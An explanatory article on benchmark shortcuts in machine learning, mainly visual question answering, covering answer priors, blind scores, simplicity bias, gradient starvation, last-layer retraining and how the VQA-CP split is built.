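# Training failures and evaluation failures in benchmarks: where shortcuts come from

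## What is a benchmark shortcut, and what are the two ways a benchmark can fail?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare machine-learning models. Its designers want to measure some ability, such as recognizing objects, reading X-rays or drawing inferences from a text, and they take a high score as evidence that a model has that ability. A shortcut is a rule that lets a model get correct answers on the benchmark without having the ability. Much of the research on shortcuts concerns visual question answering (VQA), in which a model gives a short answer to a question about an image.

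A VQA model that answers "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" without seeing the picture will usually be right. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) describes strongly biased models that give this answer whatever the image shows, because the data contains too few bananas of other colors. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) encountered the same scarcity in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, when they asked crowd workers to pick, from 24 similar photographs, one that would change the answer to a given question. They use the banana question as an example of one for which workers typically could not find such a photograph. *Language bias in Visual Question Answering* (2021), a survey, gives a model calling an unripe green banana yellow as a classic case. The cue, meaning the input feature that the shortcut uses, is the wording of the question.

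A model picks up such a habit from the training set, the examples from which it learns. Researchers then score it on a test set of questions it has not seen. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presents this division as the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Model builders may do what they like with the training set, and researchers rank the models by their scores on the test set. The usual way to make the two sets is a random split, which divides a common pool of examples by chance.

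How often a model with the banana habit is right depends on the answer prior, which is how often each answer is correct for a given type of question, regardless of the image. Goyal and colleagues found that in the first large VQA dataset, "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

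Researchers measure the effect by withholding the image and recording the model's score, called its blind score. On that dataset, answering "yes" to every question scored 27.4%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports a score of 35.1% for a rule that uses only the first few words of the question and gives the most common training answer for that type of question. A network that processed the whole question without the image reached 48.2% in tests by Goyal and colleagues. A similar network with the image reached 54.4%, so the vision-blind gap, the score with the image minus the blind score, was about six points. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, a stronger model, scored 60.4%.

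Recent models show the same pattern on newer benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the visual material, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That figure is not corrected for chance, and one of the six, a radiology benchmark, consists of yes/no questions, on which random guessing gets about half right. Accuracy without the images also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess. High accuracy without the images shows only that many questions can be answered without them. A model that is given the image may still use it to answer those questions.

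*Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a shortcut by its effect on the test. A pattern is an exploitable shortcut if and only if it makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding, whether the pattern is a true fact about the world or an accident of sampling. The yellow banana can therefore be a shortcut even though most bananas are yellow. Similarly, refrigerators are mostly 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model asked for the height of a refrigerator in a picture can do well by recalling the usual height and measuring nothing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought many such cases together under the name shortcut learning, defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The two definitions can disagree,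 because recalling the usual height would still work in most kitchens. The first definition is more useful for judging a benchmark, because the refrigerator question fails to measure vision whether or not the rule works elsewhere.

### Training failure and evaluation failure

Brown and colleagues distinguish two faults that can cause a shortcut. A training failure occurs when biased training data prevents a model from generalizing robustly. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, said instead that the biased data prevents models from "learning robust features", which would not cover a model that may have learned the right feature but still does not rely on it. An evaluation failure occurs when the test set itself contains artifacts, which are regularities left over from making the dataset that make answers predictable from a cue. These artifacts let a model score well for the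 wrong reasons, however good its training was.

The 2021 survey distinguished bias that the model generates from bias in the distribution of the data. Brown and colleagues instead divide the data into what the model learns from and what researchers score it on. This matters in practice because adding photographs of green bananas to the training set may teach a model to use the image rather than assume bananas are yellow, but the score will not show whether it worked if every banana in the test set is yellow. Adding green bananas only to the test set reveals the model's assumption but doesn't correct it.

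### When a shortcut raises a score

A shortcut raises a score only if the model has learned it and it works on the test set. The simplest kind of shortcut gives every question of type t the same answer, m, which is the most common answer to that type in the training set. Write p(a | t) for the share of training questions of type t that have the answer a, and q(a | t) for the same share in the test set. Then m is the answer with the largest p(a | t), and the shortcut's accuracy on that type is q(m | t). For example, a model that has learned to answer "What sport is" questions with "tennis" gets 41% of them right if tennis is the answer to 41% of them in the test set, and none right if tennis is never the answer.

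School exams can have shortcuts too. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists "longest option is correct answer" among the flaws that favor test-wise students, and attributes it to question writers wanting to make the correct answer indisputable. The example in the table is a student who has learned to pick the longest option.

| Shortcut and test | Everyday example | Visible symptom |
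|---|---|---|
| Acquired and rewarded (both failures) | The student sits an exam on which the longest option is usually correct | High score, much of which survives without the image |
| Acquired, not rewarded (training failure) | The same student sits an exam on which length gives nothing away | Lower score than on the flawed exam; errors pile up on the answer the shortcut gives |
| Not acquired, rewarded (evaluation failure) | A student who works out every answer sits the flawed exam | None in this student's score; the flaw shows once somebody learns the rule |
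| Neither | That student sits the sound exam | Blind score near guessing, and still there after attempts to learn the cues |

A real exam can move from one of these rows to another between years. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* reports that in Spain's entrance exam for medical specialties, the correct answer was most often option 3 or 4 in 2009, but this imbalance disappeared in 2010. A candidate who had noticed it would have gained by guessing 3 or 4 in 2009 but not in 2010. The gain across a class can be small. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* reports a mean score of 0.66 on questions whose longest choice is correct, against 0.62 on questions without that flaw. These were different questions, so some of the gap may come from their content.

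*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a clear recent example of a test that does not reward a shortcut models have acquired. It contains 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair shows a familiar thing with its usual number of parts, and the other is the same picture edited to change that number, for instance by giving a rabbit four ears. Sixteen vision-language models counted the parts correctly in 91.6% of the ordinary images and 49.5% of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' errors on altered images, 77% gave the usual count, as one would expect if the models were recalling the number rather than counting badly. The usual count is also the right answer on the ordinary images, so accuracy there cannot distinguish a model that counts from one that remembers. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the ordinary images,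 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four of the models added only 3.8 points on the altered images. They also found that the models' internal activations partly contained the evidence needed to count correctly. This supports the revised definition of a training failure, since the models seem to have had the information and underused it. They did not establish which training data produced the habit.

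The opposite case, a test that rewards a shortcut the model has not yet learned, is harder to see. Brown and colleagues show it on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, such as the size of a room or the number of chairs in it. They scored LLaVA-Video-7B with and without the video. Its blind score was 25.9%, below the 34.0% from always giving the most frequent answer to each kind of question, so it had evidently not picked up the benchmark's answer priors. They then trained it on 10,000 more questions, generated by the same procedure from separate scenes. The blind score rose from 25.9% to 44.7% and the score with video rose from 36.7% to 57.1%, so the gap between them widened by only 1.6 points. The test set had not changed, so the shortcut was already there before the model learned to use it.

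This result limits what we can conclude from a low blind score. In the blind control of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, a model solved 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. It solved 67 at least once, mostly two-way questions where a guess sometimes succeeds. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 2 of 85 items from the question alone. Both tests appear hard to solve without visual input, although GPT-5.5 did no better on the second test with the image at the same minimal reasoning setting, so that control is better evidence about the questions than about the model's vision. But VSI-Bench would also have passed this kind of check before the extra training. Telling the last two rows of the table apart requires trying to learn the cues. Brown and colleagues do this with their Test-set Stress-Test, which trains a blind model on part of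 the test questions and scores it on the rest.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Holding back a test set guards against mistaking memorization of the training examples for success, but not against an artifact that runs through the whole dataset. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these images correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. A random split preserves all these regularities in the test set, so you can't tell from the score which rule a network has learned. Their network had learned position, and when they moved the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance.

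A random split makes q(a | t) nearly equal to p(a | t), so the most common training answer is also the most common test answer, and the shortcut scores about as well as any fixed answer could. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because a larger random sample only makes the two sets more alike. Agrawal and colleagues call random splits "fundamentally problematic" where answer priors are strong, so they built VQA-CP, a division of the VQA data in which the priors differ between training and test.

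Asadi and colleagues give an example using ReXVQA, a benchmark of roughly 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with a public training set and a private test set. They removed the images and trained a small text-only language model on the public questions and answers. The model outscored every frontier model in the comparison on the private test and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It had not seen the test questions before, but they contained the same regularities it had learned from the training set.

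They had chosen a base model released a year before ReXVQA, so the model probably had not seen the test answers. If it had, the fault would have been contamination, in which test questions or their answers enter a model's training data and the model can recall them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from task contamination, a milder case in which only the benchmark's training examples enter the data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the severe form. All the frontier models tested could reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the benchmark's programming tasks. Fresh questions from the same source remove contamination until they leak too, but they do not remove an artifact, because the procedure that created it also produced the new questions.

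## How does biased training data keep a model from relying on the right features?

A model that answers "yellow" when asked the color of a green banana has not used the fruit's color in the picture, the one part of its input that determines the answer. Researchers call such a part the core feature, and they call a part that only correlates with the answer, such as the wording of the question, a spurious feature. There are two accounts of how biased training data makes a model depend on the spurious feature. In one, the model never learns the core feature, because the spurious one is enough to answer the training examples correctly. In the other, the model learns both, but the spurious feature has more weight in the final answer.

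If a model never learned to detect the color of the fruit, it needs new training, but if it detects the color and gives it too little weight, adjusting the last step may be enough. This distinction also affects whether Brown and colleagues were right to drop "learning robust features" from their definition of a training failure, since that phrase implies that a failing model hasn't learned those features. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on data in which researchers could control how strongly the spurious feature correlated with the label.

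### Simplicity bias

Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on some of the training examples. It tends to find simple rules, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. If all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, it needs four.

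In one of their datasets, each example consisted of 50 numbers, any of which predicted the label perfectly. One was a simple feature of the one-cut kind, and the other 49 were complex five-band features. After training several kinds of network on this data, they shuffled some of the features among the test examples so that those features no longer carried information about the label. The networks still separated the two classes perfectly when all 49 complex features were shuffled, but shuffling the one simple feature reduced their performance to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex features.

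Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly, and replacing the photograph with a random one had no effect on their output. The photographs alone would have been enough for 95.4% accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, while each complex feature predicted it with 100% accuracy. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data from the same source. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on an in-distribution test, one drawn at random from the same pool as the training data.

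These shuffling tests measure only a network's outputs, and a network could represent the truck internally without using it. In the same paper, Shah and colleagues also analyzed a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and many irrelevant numbers. They proved that after training, the weights on the three-band feature have barely moved from their random starting values, so in that setting the network has not learned that feature. But both features predict the label perfectly there, so the network can classify every training example correctly using only the simple one.

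### How a shortcut uses up the learning signal

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) explains why a network might stop learning once it has found one good feature. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contributes little to further training. If a shortcut handles most examples, little signal remains for learning anything else.

The arithmetic is easiest for a question with two possible answers. The network produces a score, and the sign of the score gives its answer. The margin γ of an example is that score with its sign arranged so that a positive margin means a correct answer and a large one means a confident correct answer. The usual training loss, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−γ)). Its slope determines how hard the example pushes on the weights, and the size of that slope is

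sigmoid(−γ) = 1 / (1 + e^γ).

The signal is also one minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. At the start of training, the margin γ is about 0, so the signal is about 0.5. If the network then learns a shortcut that raises the margin to 4, the signal falls to 1/(1 + e^4), or about 0.018. The example now contributes about 28 times less to learning every feature that would help classify it, including the core feature.

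Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a two-way classification task with two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the examples. For the proof, they treat the network as a linear function of its weights, a good approximation for very wide networks. They prove that the response to the weaker feature falls, but not that it falls to zero.

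In a small demonstration, they also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this. Penalizing large output scores led the network to learn a curved boundary that used both positions. That fits the explanation, since the penalty keeps the dominant feature from driving the margin up and shutting off the training signal.

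When the training data contains counterexamples, meaning examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, even a few of them can supply most of the signal. A shortcut that gives most examples a margin of 4 gives a counterexample a margin of −4, so the counterexample's signal is sigmoid(4), or about 0.982. In a set of 100 training examples with 5 counterexamples, the 95 ordinary examples contribute 95 × 0.018, or about 1.7 in total, and the 5 counterexamples contribute about 4.9.

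### A proof for one kind of shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out how this competition develops throughout training. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). This rule is hard to learn because neither number predicts the label without the other. The third number, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples and helps predict it by itself. The remaining numbers are noise.

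The network provably ends up relying on the shortcut. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples, even with roughly enough data to learn XOR if the third number were uninformative. The proof divides training into phases. At first the shortcut and the XOR feature both grow exponentially, but the shortcut starts out larger by a factor of about the square root of d. Once the margins on ordinary examples become large, the sigmoid factor shrinks and the XOR feature nearly stops growing.

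The assumptions are restrictive. The network has two layers, starts with small weights, and receives a fresh batch of examples at every step. Most importantly, λ must shrink toward zero as d grows, so that counterexamples become vanishingly rare. The proof also covers only a limited period of training, so it does not show that the network would never learn XOR. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated training with 100 inputs and a larger, fixed share of counterexamples, several neurons began to learn the XOR feature around step 500. With enough counterexamples, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

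The same paper's simplified model of a single neuron shows why the share matters so much. The shortcut keeps growing as long as the ordinary examples push it up harder than the counterexamples push it down, which happens while (1 − λ) × sigmoid(−γ) is larger than λ × sigmoid(γ). The two sides become equal at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), where each is λ(1 − λ). The core feature is correct on both kinds of example, so both push it up, by a total of 2λ(1 − λ). The table gives the values for several shares, assuming that the core feature is still weak.

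| Share of counterexamples (λ) | Margin at which the shortcut stops growing | Average signal left for the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.002 |

Without counterexamples, the shortcut never stops growing and the signal for the core feature fades toward zero, but even a few counterexamples ensure that some signal always remains. The answer priors in VQA are far from the extreme end of this table. Even for the "Do you see a" questions, 87% of which had the answer "yes", a model that had fully learned the prior would still receive an average signal of about 0.23, nearly half its initial value, if the other answers were all "no". By this reasoning, a bias of that size should slow the learning of visual features but not stop it.

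### Last-layer retraining

The second account relies on a method for testing what a trained network has learned. In most classifiers, a long series of layers turns the input into a list of numbers, and one last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers to reach a decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on biased data, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on a small balanced set in which the spurious feature did not predict the label. If the refitted network does well, the frozen layers must already have carried information about the core feature.

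The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird in 4,555 images and conflicts with it in 240, or 5%. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

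Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often bird and background matched in the training data. Before any retraining, they tested the networks on the same birds against a plain gray background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
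| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Gray backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background in training scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94.0% once the background was removed. It could recognize the birds about as well as a network trained without the bias, but a conflicting background overrode what it recognized. The network trained only on gray backgrounds (last row) could not have learned the shortcut from this data, yet it still scored just 75.2% on ordinary images (first column). Some of the errors on mismatched images may therefore come from unfamiliar scenery rather than a learned link between water and waterbirds.

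Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on the standard dataset from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy, weighted by the mix of groups in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The repaired network would therefore look worse than the biased one on an ordinary random split, where the shortcut that the repair removed improves accuracy. The method also raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% in recognizing blond hair in photographs of faces, where gender is the spurious feature. The gain was smaller, from 65.9% to 74.7%, in language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are the spurious cue.

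### Core features behind an accuracy of 0%

The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so they could recognize many things before training on any biased examples. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments on networks that started from random weights. They used Dominoes, a family of datasets built like Shah and colleagues' two-part pictures. The top half of each image shows a handwritten zero or one, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half, the core feature, shows a seven or a nine in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The digit on top agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

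At 100% correlation, the networks scored 0% on their worst group, meaning they followed the digit on top every time the two halves of an image conflicted. Yet a new last layer, fitted on balanced data, could recover the core feature with high accuracy in the first two versions, reaching 99% for the sevens and nines. The recovered accuracy was low in the car-and-truck version. At 99% and 95% correlation, the core feature was recoverable with high accuracy in all three versions.

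A network that always gives the wrong answer on conflicting images may thus still contain what it needs to give the right one. A control in the paper's appendix weakens the most striking part of this result. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, without the bottom halves, then fitted a last layer on the complete images. These networks reached 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. General-purpose edge and stroke detectors learned from zeros and ones are evidently enough to tell a coat from a dress fairly well.

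At perfect correlation, the networks trained on complete images clearly beat this control only on the sevens and nines. Results on the other two versions were comparable, so they give no sign that training taught the networks anything specific about the core feature. At 99% and 95% correlation, the networks beat the control on all three versions. The evidence that networks learn the core feature is therefore good when the training data contains at least a few counterexamples and weak when it contains none.

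This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Shah and colleagues, who examined the car-and-truck images only at perfect correlation and measured only the network's output. Neither study found good evidence that the network learns to tell cars from trucks at perfect correlation, but it does learn to when one image in a hundred is a counterexample.

### Why group-robust training helps

Several training methods aim to raise worst-group accuracy directly. The best known, group DRO, uses group labels to minimize the error on the worst group instead of the average error. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO makes a network learn better features. They retrained the last layer of networks trained with group DRO and of networks trained in the standard way. On Waterbirds, this removed group DRO's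 advantage. Worst-group accuracy before retraining was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO, and after retraining it was 91.1% and 90.0%.

Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after the last layers were refitted. Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on one satellite-image dataset whose test images came from later years. Group DRO seems mostly to find a better weighting of features that standard training also learns. These results strongly support the second account for these datasets.

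But on Waterbirds, most of what retraining recovers was in the network before the biased training began. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer on balanced data, with no other training on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on the biased images. A larger network, pretrained on a collection that includes many of the same bird species, scored 94.0% without the biased training and 94.3% with it. Waterbirds can therefore show that biased training leaves the core feature in place, but it provides little evidence about whether a network can learn a core feature from biased data.

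The other image datasets are more informative, because training on them did improve the features of every network tested. On the hair-color task, the highest worst-group accuracy was 88.3% without this training and 92.2% with it.

The quality of the features still limits what reweighting can do. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and the standard network in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests classified only 21.4% of such images by shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures stripped of their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on those pictures reached 81.4%. The frozen layers held some information about shape, but retraining the last layer could not match training the whole network.

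### When each account holds

Experiments so far suggest that whether a model relies on the right features depends on how rare the counterexamples are and how much simpler the spurious feature is. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine both factors in a mathematical model. Let α be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. In their model, the network learns the spurious feature first if that feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature. At α = 95% the multiplier is 0.9, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger to be learned first. They also tracked a network during training on Waterbirds, and its response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

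A network that learns a spurious feature first can still learn the core feature later. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) followed training to the end on artificial data, where they could set the difficulty of both features. In one version, the core feature was the parity of ten binary inputs (whether an even or odd number of them had a given value), and the spurious feature was the parity of four others. The network had an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the core feature. Strengthening the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. Even when the two features agreed in 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

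With unlimited data, then, models that seemed never to learn the core feature did eventually learn it. But real training sets and training runs are finite, and Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature led to worse results when data was limited. The same bias could fit the first account in a short training run and the second in a long one.

They also found out why retraining the last layer works. The neurons split into two groups, one responding to the spurious feature and the other to the core feature. The first group kept responding to the spurious feature even after the network had fully learned the core feature. Retraining helped mainly by reducing the weight on that group's output. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same split in their simulations.

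Label quality also matters. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) showed that last-layer retraining can fail when the relationship between the core feature and the label is noisy, for example because annotators made mistakes. The paper analyzes a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. If c is the variance of the noise between the core feature and the label, and s is the variance of the noise between the label and the spurious feature, training error is lowest when the network puts a share s/(c + s) of its weight on the core feature and the rest on the spurious one.

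The core feature gets 80% of the weight if its noise variance is a quarter of the spurious feature's, but only 20% if it is four times as large. In the second case, a new last layer must scale up the weak core signal, which also scales up what remains of the spurious feature, and that is pure noise once the correlation is gone. Ye and colleagues proved that in the first case the error after retraining is at most 25% above the best achievable. When the core feature is the noisier of the two, they proved no such guarantee is possible, and the excess error can grow with the ratio of the variances.

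The same pattern appeared in pretrained networks on Dominoes images. Training on the biased data improved the networks' features when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and made them worse than the pretrained features when it was noisier. Waterbirds is a favorable case for retraining by this measure, because the bird always matches the label, while the background doesn't in 5% of images. A benchmark with ambiguous questions or careless labels would be less favorable.

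### Where in the network the problem lies

If a network represents the core feature but gives more weight to others, the fault may lie in its final layers rather than its early ones. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) examined this by mixing sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, set 8 decibels quieter. A model received one or five labeled examples of each new class, then classified more clips. The backgrounds of these clips matched those of the labeled examples in some tests and differed in others.

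Accuracy was usually lower when the backgrounds changed. Abu Ayoub and colleagues examined two small networks layer by layer and found that this gap was already present after the first block of layers. The background therefore affects the representation from the beginning, not just in the last layer. The networks may still have represented the cough, because both accounts allow the spurious feature to be present throughout the network and differ only over whether the core feature is there as well.

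The rest of the study suggests that a model's features can contain the right information even when the classifier doesn't use it well. The researchers froze large pretrained audio models and changed only the final classification step. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-Audio and five labeled examples per class, a method that compares each clip with the average of each class lost 9.7 points when the backgrounds changed. A method that spreads labels among neighboring clips lost only 1.5 points with the same features. Each clip is represented by a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in space. Changing the background probably mostly altered the arrow's length and left its direction largely intact. A method that depends on absolute distance can then assign the clip to the wrong class because the length has changed.

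This fits the second account, with two qualifications. In one of the small networks, the background also affected the direction, so ignoring length did not close the gap. The misleading link between sound and background in these tests also came from a few labeled examples the model received at test time, whereas the misleading link in the image experiments came from thousands of training images.

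### Does biased data prevent feature learning?

Biased training data can prevent a network from learning the right features. This happens in the setting of Shah and colleagues' theorem, and probably in networks trained on images of cars and trucks placed under a digit that always matches the class. It can also happen when training ends before the network has had time to learn a difficult feature. In most of the datasets on which researchers have tried last-layer retraining, however, the networks had usable information about the core feature but gave it too little weight. Biased data also cannot prevent a network from learning what it already knows from pretraining, although Ye and colleagues' results suggest that it can damage that knowledge.

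Brown and colleagues' revised wording, that biased data prevents a model from generalizing robustly, is true in all these cases, but it is less specific because it does not indicate whether a new last layer would be enough to repair the model. That depends on the training data, especially whether it contains any counterexamples and how reliable its labels are.

None of these experiments used a VQA model. The closest evidence is the counting study by Alzahrani and colleagues, in which models that combine images and text seemed to have the right evidence but underuse it. A direct test would freeze a VQA model trained on biased questions and fit a new answer layer on questions whose wording does not give away the answer. Most VQA models start from an image network that could already distinguish a green banana from a yellow one, so the test would need a control like the one for Waterbirds, using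 the same image network before any training on the biased questions.

Unlike classifying bird photographs, VQA requires a model to connect the image to a question. To answer "What color is the banana?", a model must find the banana, register its color and connect that color to the question. The image features could contain the color even if the model had never learned to make that connection, and a new answer layer might not be able to supply it. Accuracy on a shifted split such as VQA-CP does not show whether a model never learned to use the image or underweights it, because both failures can produce the same wrong answers.

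## How does VQA-CP test for a training failure, and what did it find?

VQA-CP, short for Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors, tests whether a model trained on biased questions can answer questions for which the bias suggests the wrong answer. Brown and colleagues cite it as their example of a training failure. Agrawal and colleagues made it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by dividing existing images and questions in a new way, after an earlier attempt to balance the data had weakened the answer priors without removing them.

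### What VQA v2 changed

The original dataset, now called VQA v1, has about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) asked crowd workers to write questions that a person looking at the picture could answer easily but a "smart robot" probably could not. Many answers could still be guessed from the question alone. People answering without the picture scored 40.8%, but a network that received only the question scored 50.4%, presumably because it had also learned which answers were common in this dataset. On questions beginning "Is there", accuracy was 86.5% without the image and 86.4% with it.

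Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 to weaken these priors, pairing original photographs with similar ones that workers had picked to change the answer to the question. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that cannot see the photographs has to give the same answer for both in a pair, so it should get at most one right. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new answer was the same as the old one. Even so, the entropy of the answers within each question type, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average.

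The shortcut kept working fairly well on VQA v2 because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, the training and test sets still have similar priors. Answering every question with the most common training answer for its type scored 32.1%, only three points less than on VQA v1.

Goyal and colleagues also in effect tested for a training failure by keeping the VQA v2 test questions fixed and changing only the training data. MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 54.2% after training on VQA v1 and 56.1% after training on a similar amount of VQA v2 data. The gain was under two points, but priors in the VQA v2 training data still helped on the test questions, so the comparison could not show how a model performs when priors don't help.

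### How the split is made

Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation questions of each dataset and split them again to create VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2. They did not use the official test questions because the answers to those are not public.

They first grouped the questions by question type and answer. The type is the first few words of the question, and there are 65 types, according to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), a later critique of how researchers used VQA-CP. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if the dog is black and the plate is white.

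A greedy procedure, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead, then assigns each group as a whole to one side:

1. It takes the next group and puts it in the test set, unless that group is already in the training set.
2. It lists the words in the test groups' question types and answers that do not yet occur in any training group.
3. It finds the unassigned group that covers the most words on this list and puts that group in the training set.
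4. It repeats these steps until the test set has about a third of the data, then puts all the remaining groups in the training set.

The word list gives a model a chance to learn the test answers during training. If "skiing" is a test answer to "What sport is", for example, it should also occur in the training set, perhaps as the answer to "What is the man doing?"

| | VQA-CP v1 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
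| Training questions (images) | 245,000 (118,000) | 438,000 (121,000) |
| Test questions (images) | 125,000 (87,000) | 220,000 (98,000) |
| Words in test questions that also occur in training | 98.04% | 99.01% |
| Test answers covered by the 1,000 most common training answers | 95.07% | 95.72% |

Unfamiliar images cannot explain a low score on VQA-CP v2, because its training and test sets contain the same kinds of image and mostly the same photographs. The original training and validation sets contain 123,287 photographs between them, so roughly 95,000 of the 98,000 photographs in the VQA-CP v2 test set must also appear in its training set, with other questions.

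The split changes which answers go with which question type. In VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. For "How many" questions, *AdaVQA* (2021) reports that "1" and "3" make up about half of the training answers, while "2" and "4" make up about three quarters of the test answers. In the earlier notation, q(a | t) is zero for every answer whose p(a | t) is above zero, so the shortcut's accuracy, q(m | t), should be zero for every question type.

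The procedure also undoes part of the balancing in VQA v2. The two photographs in a pair have different answers to the same question, so they belong to different groups, and one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. If a yes/no question type occurs in both sets, one set gets the questions answered "yes" and the other gets those answered "no". This also happens in VQA-CP v1, where "Is there a" questions have the answer "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

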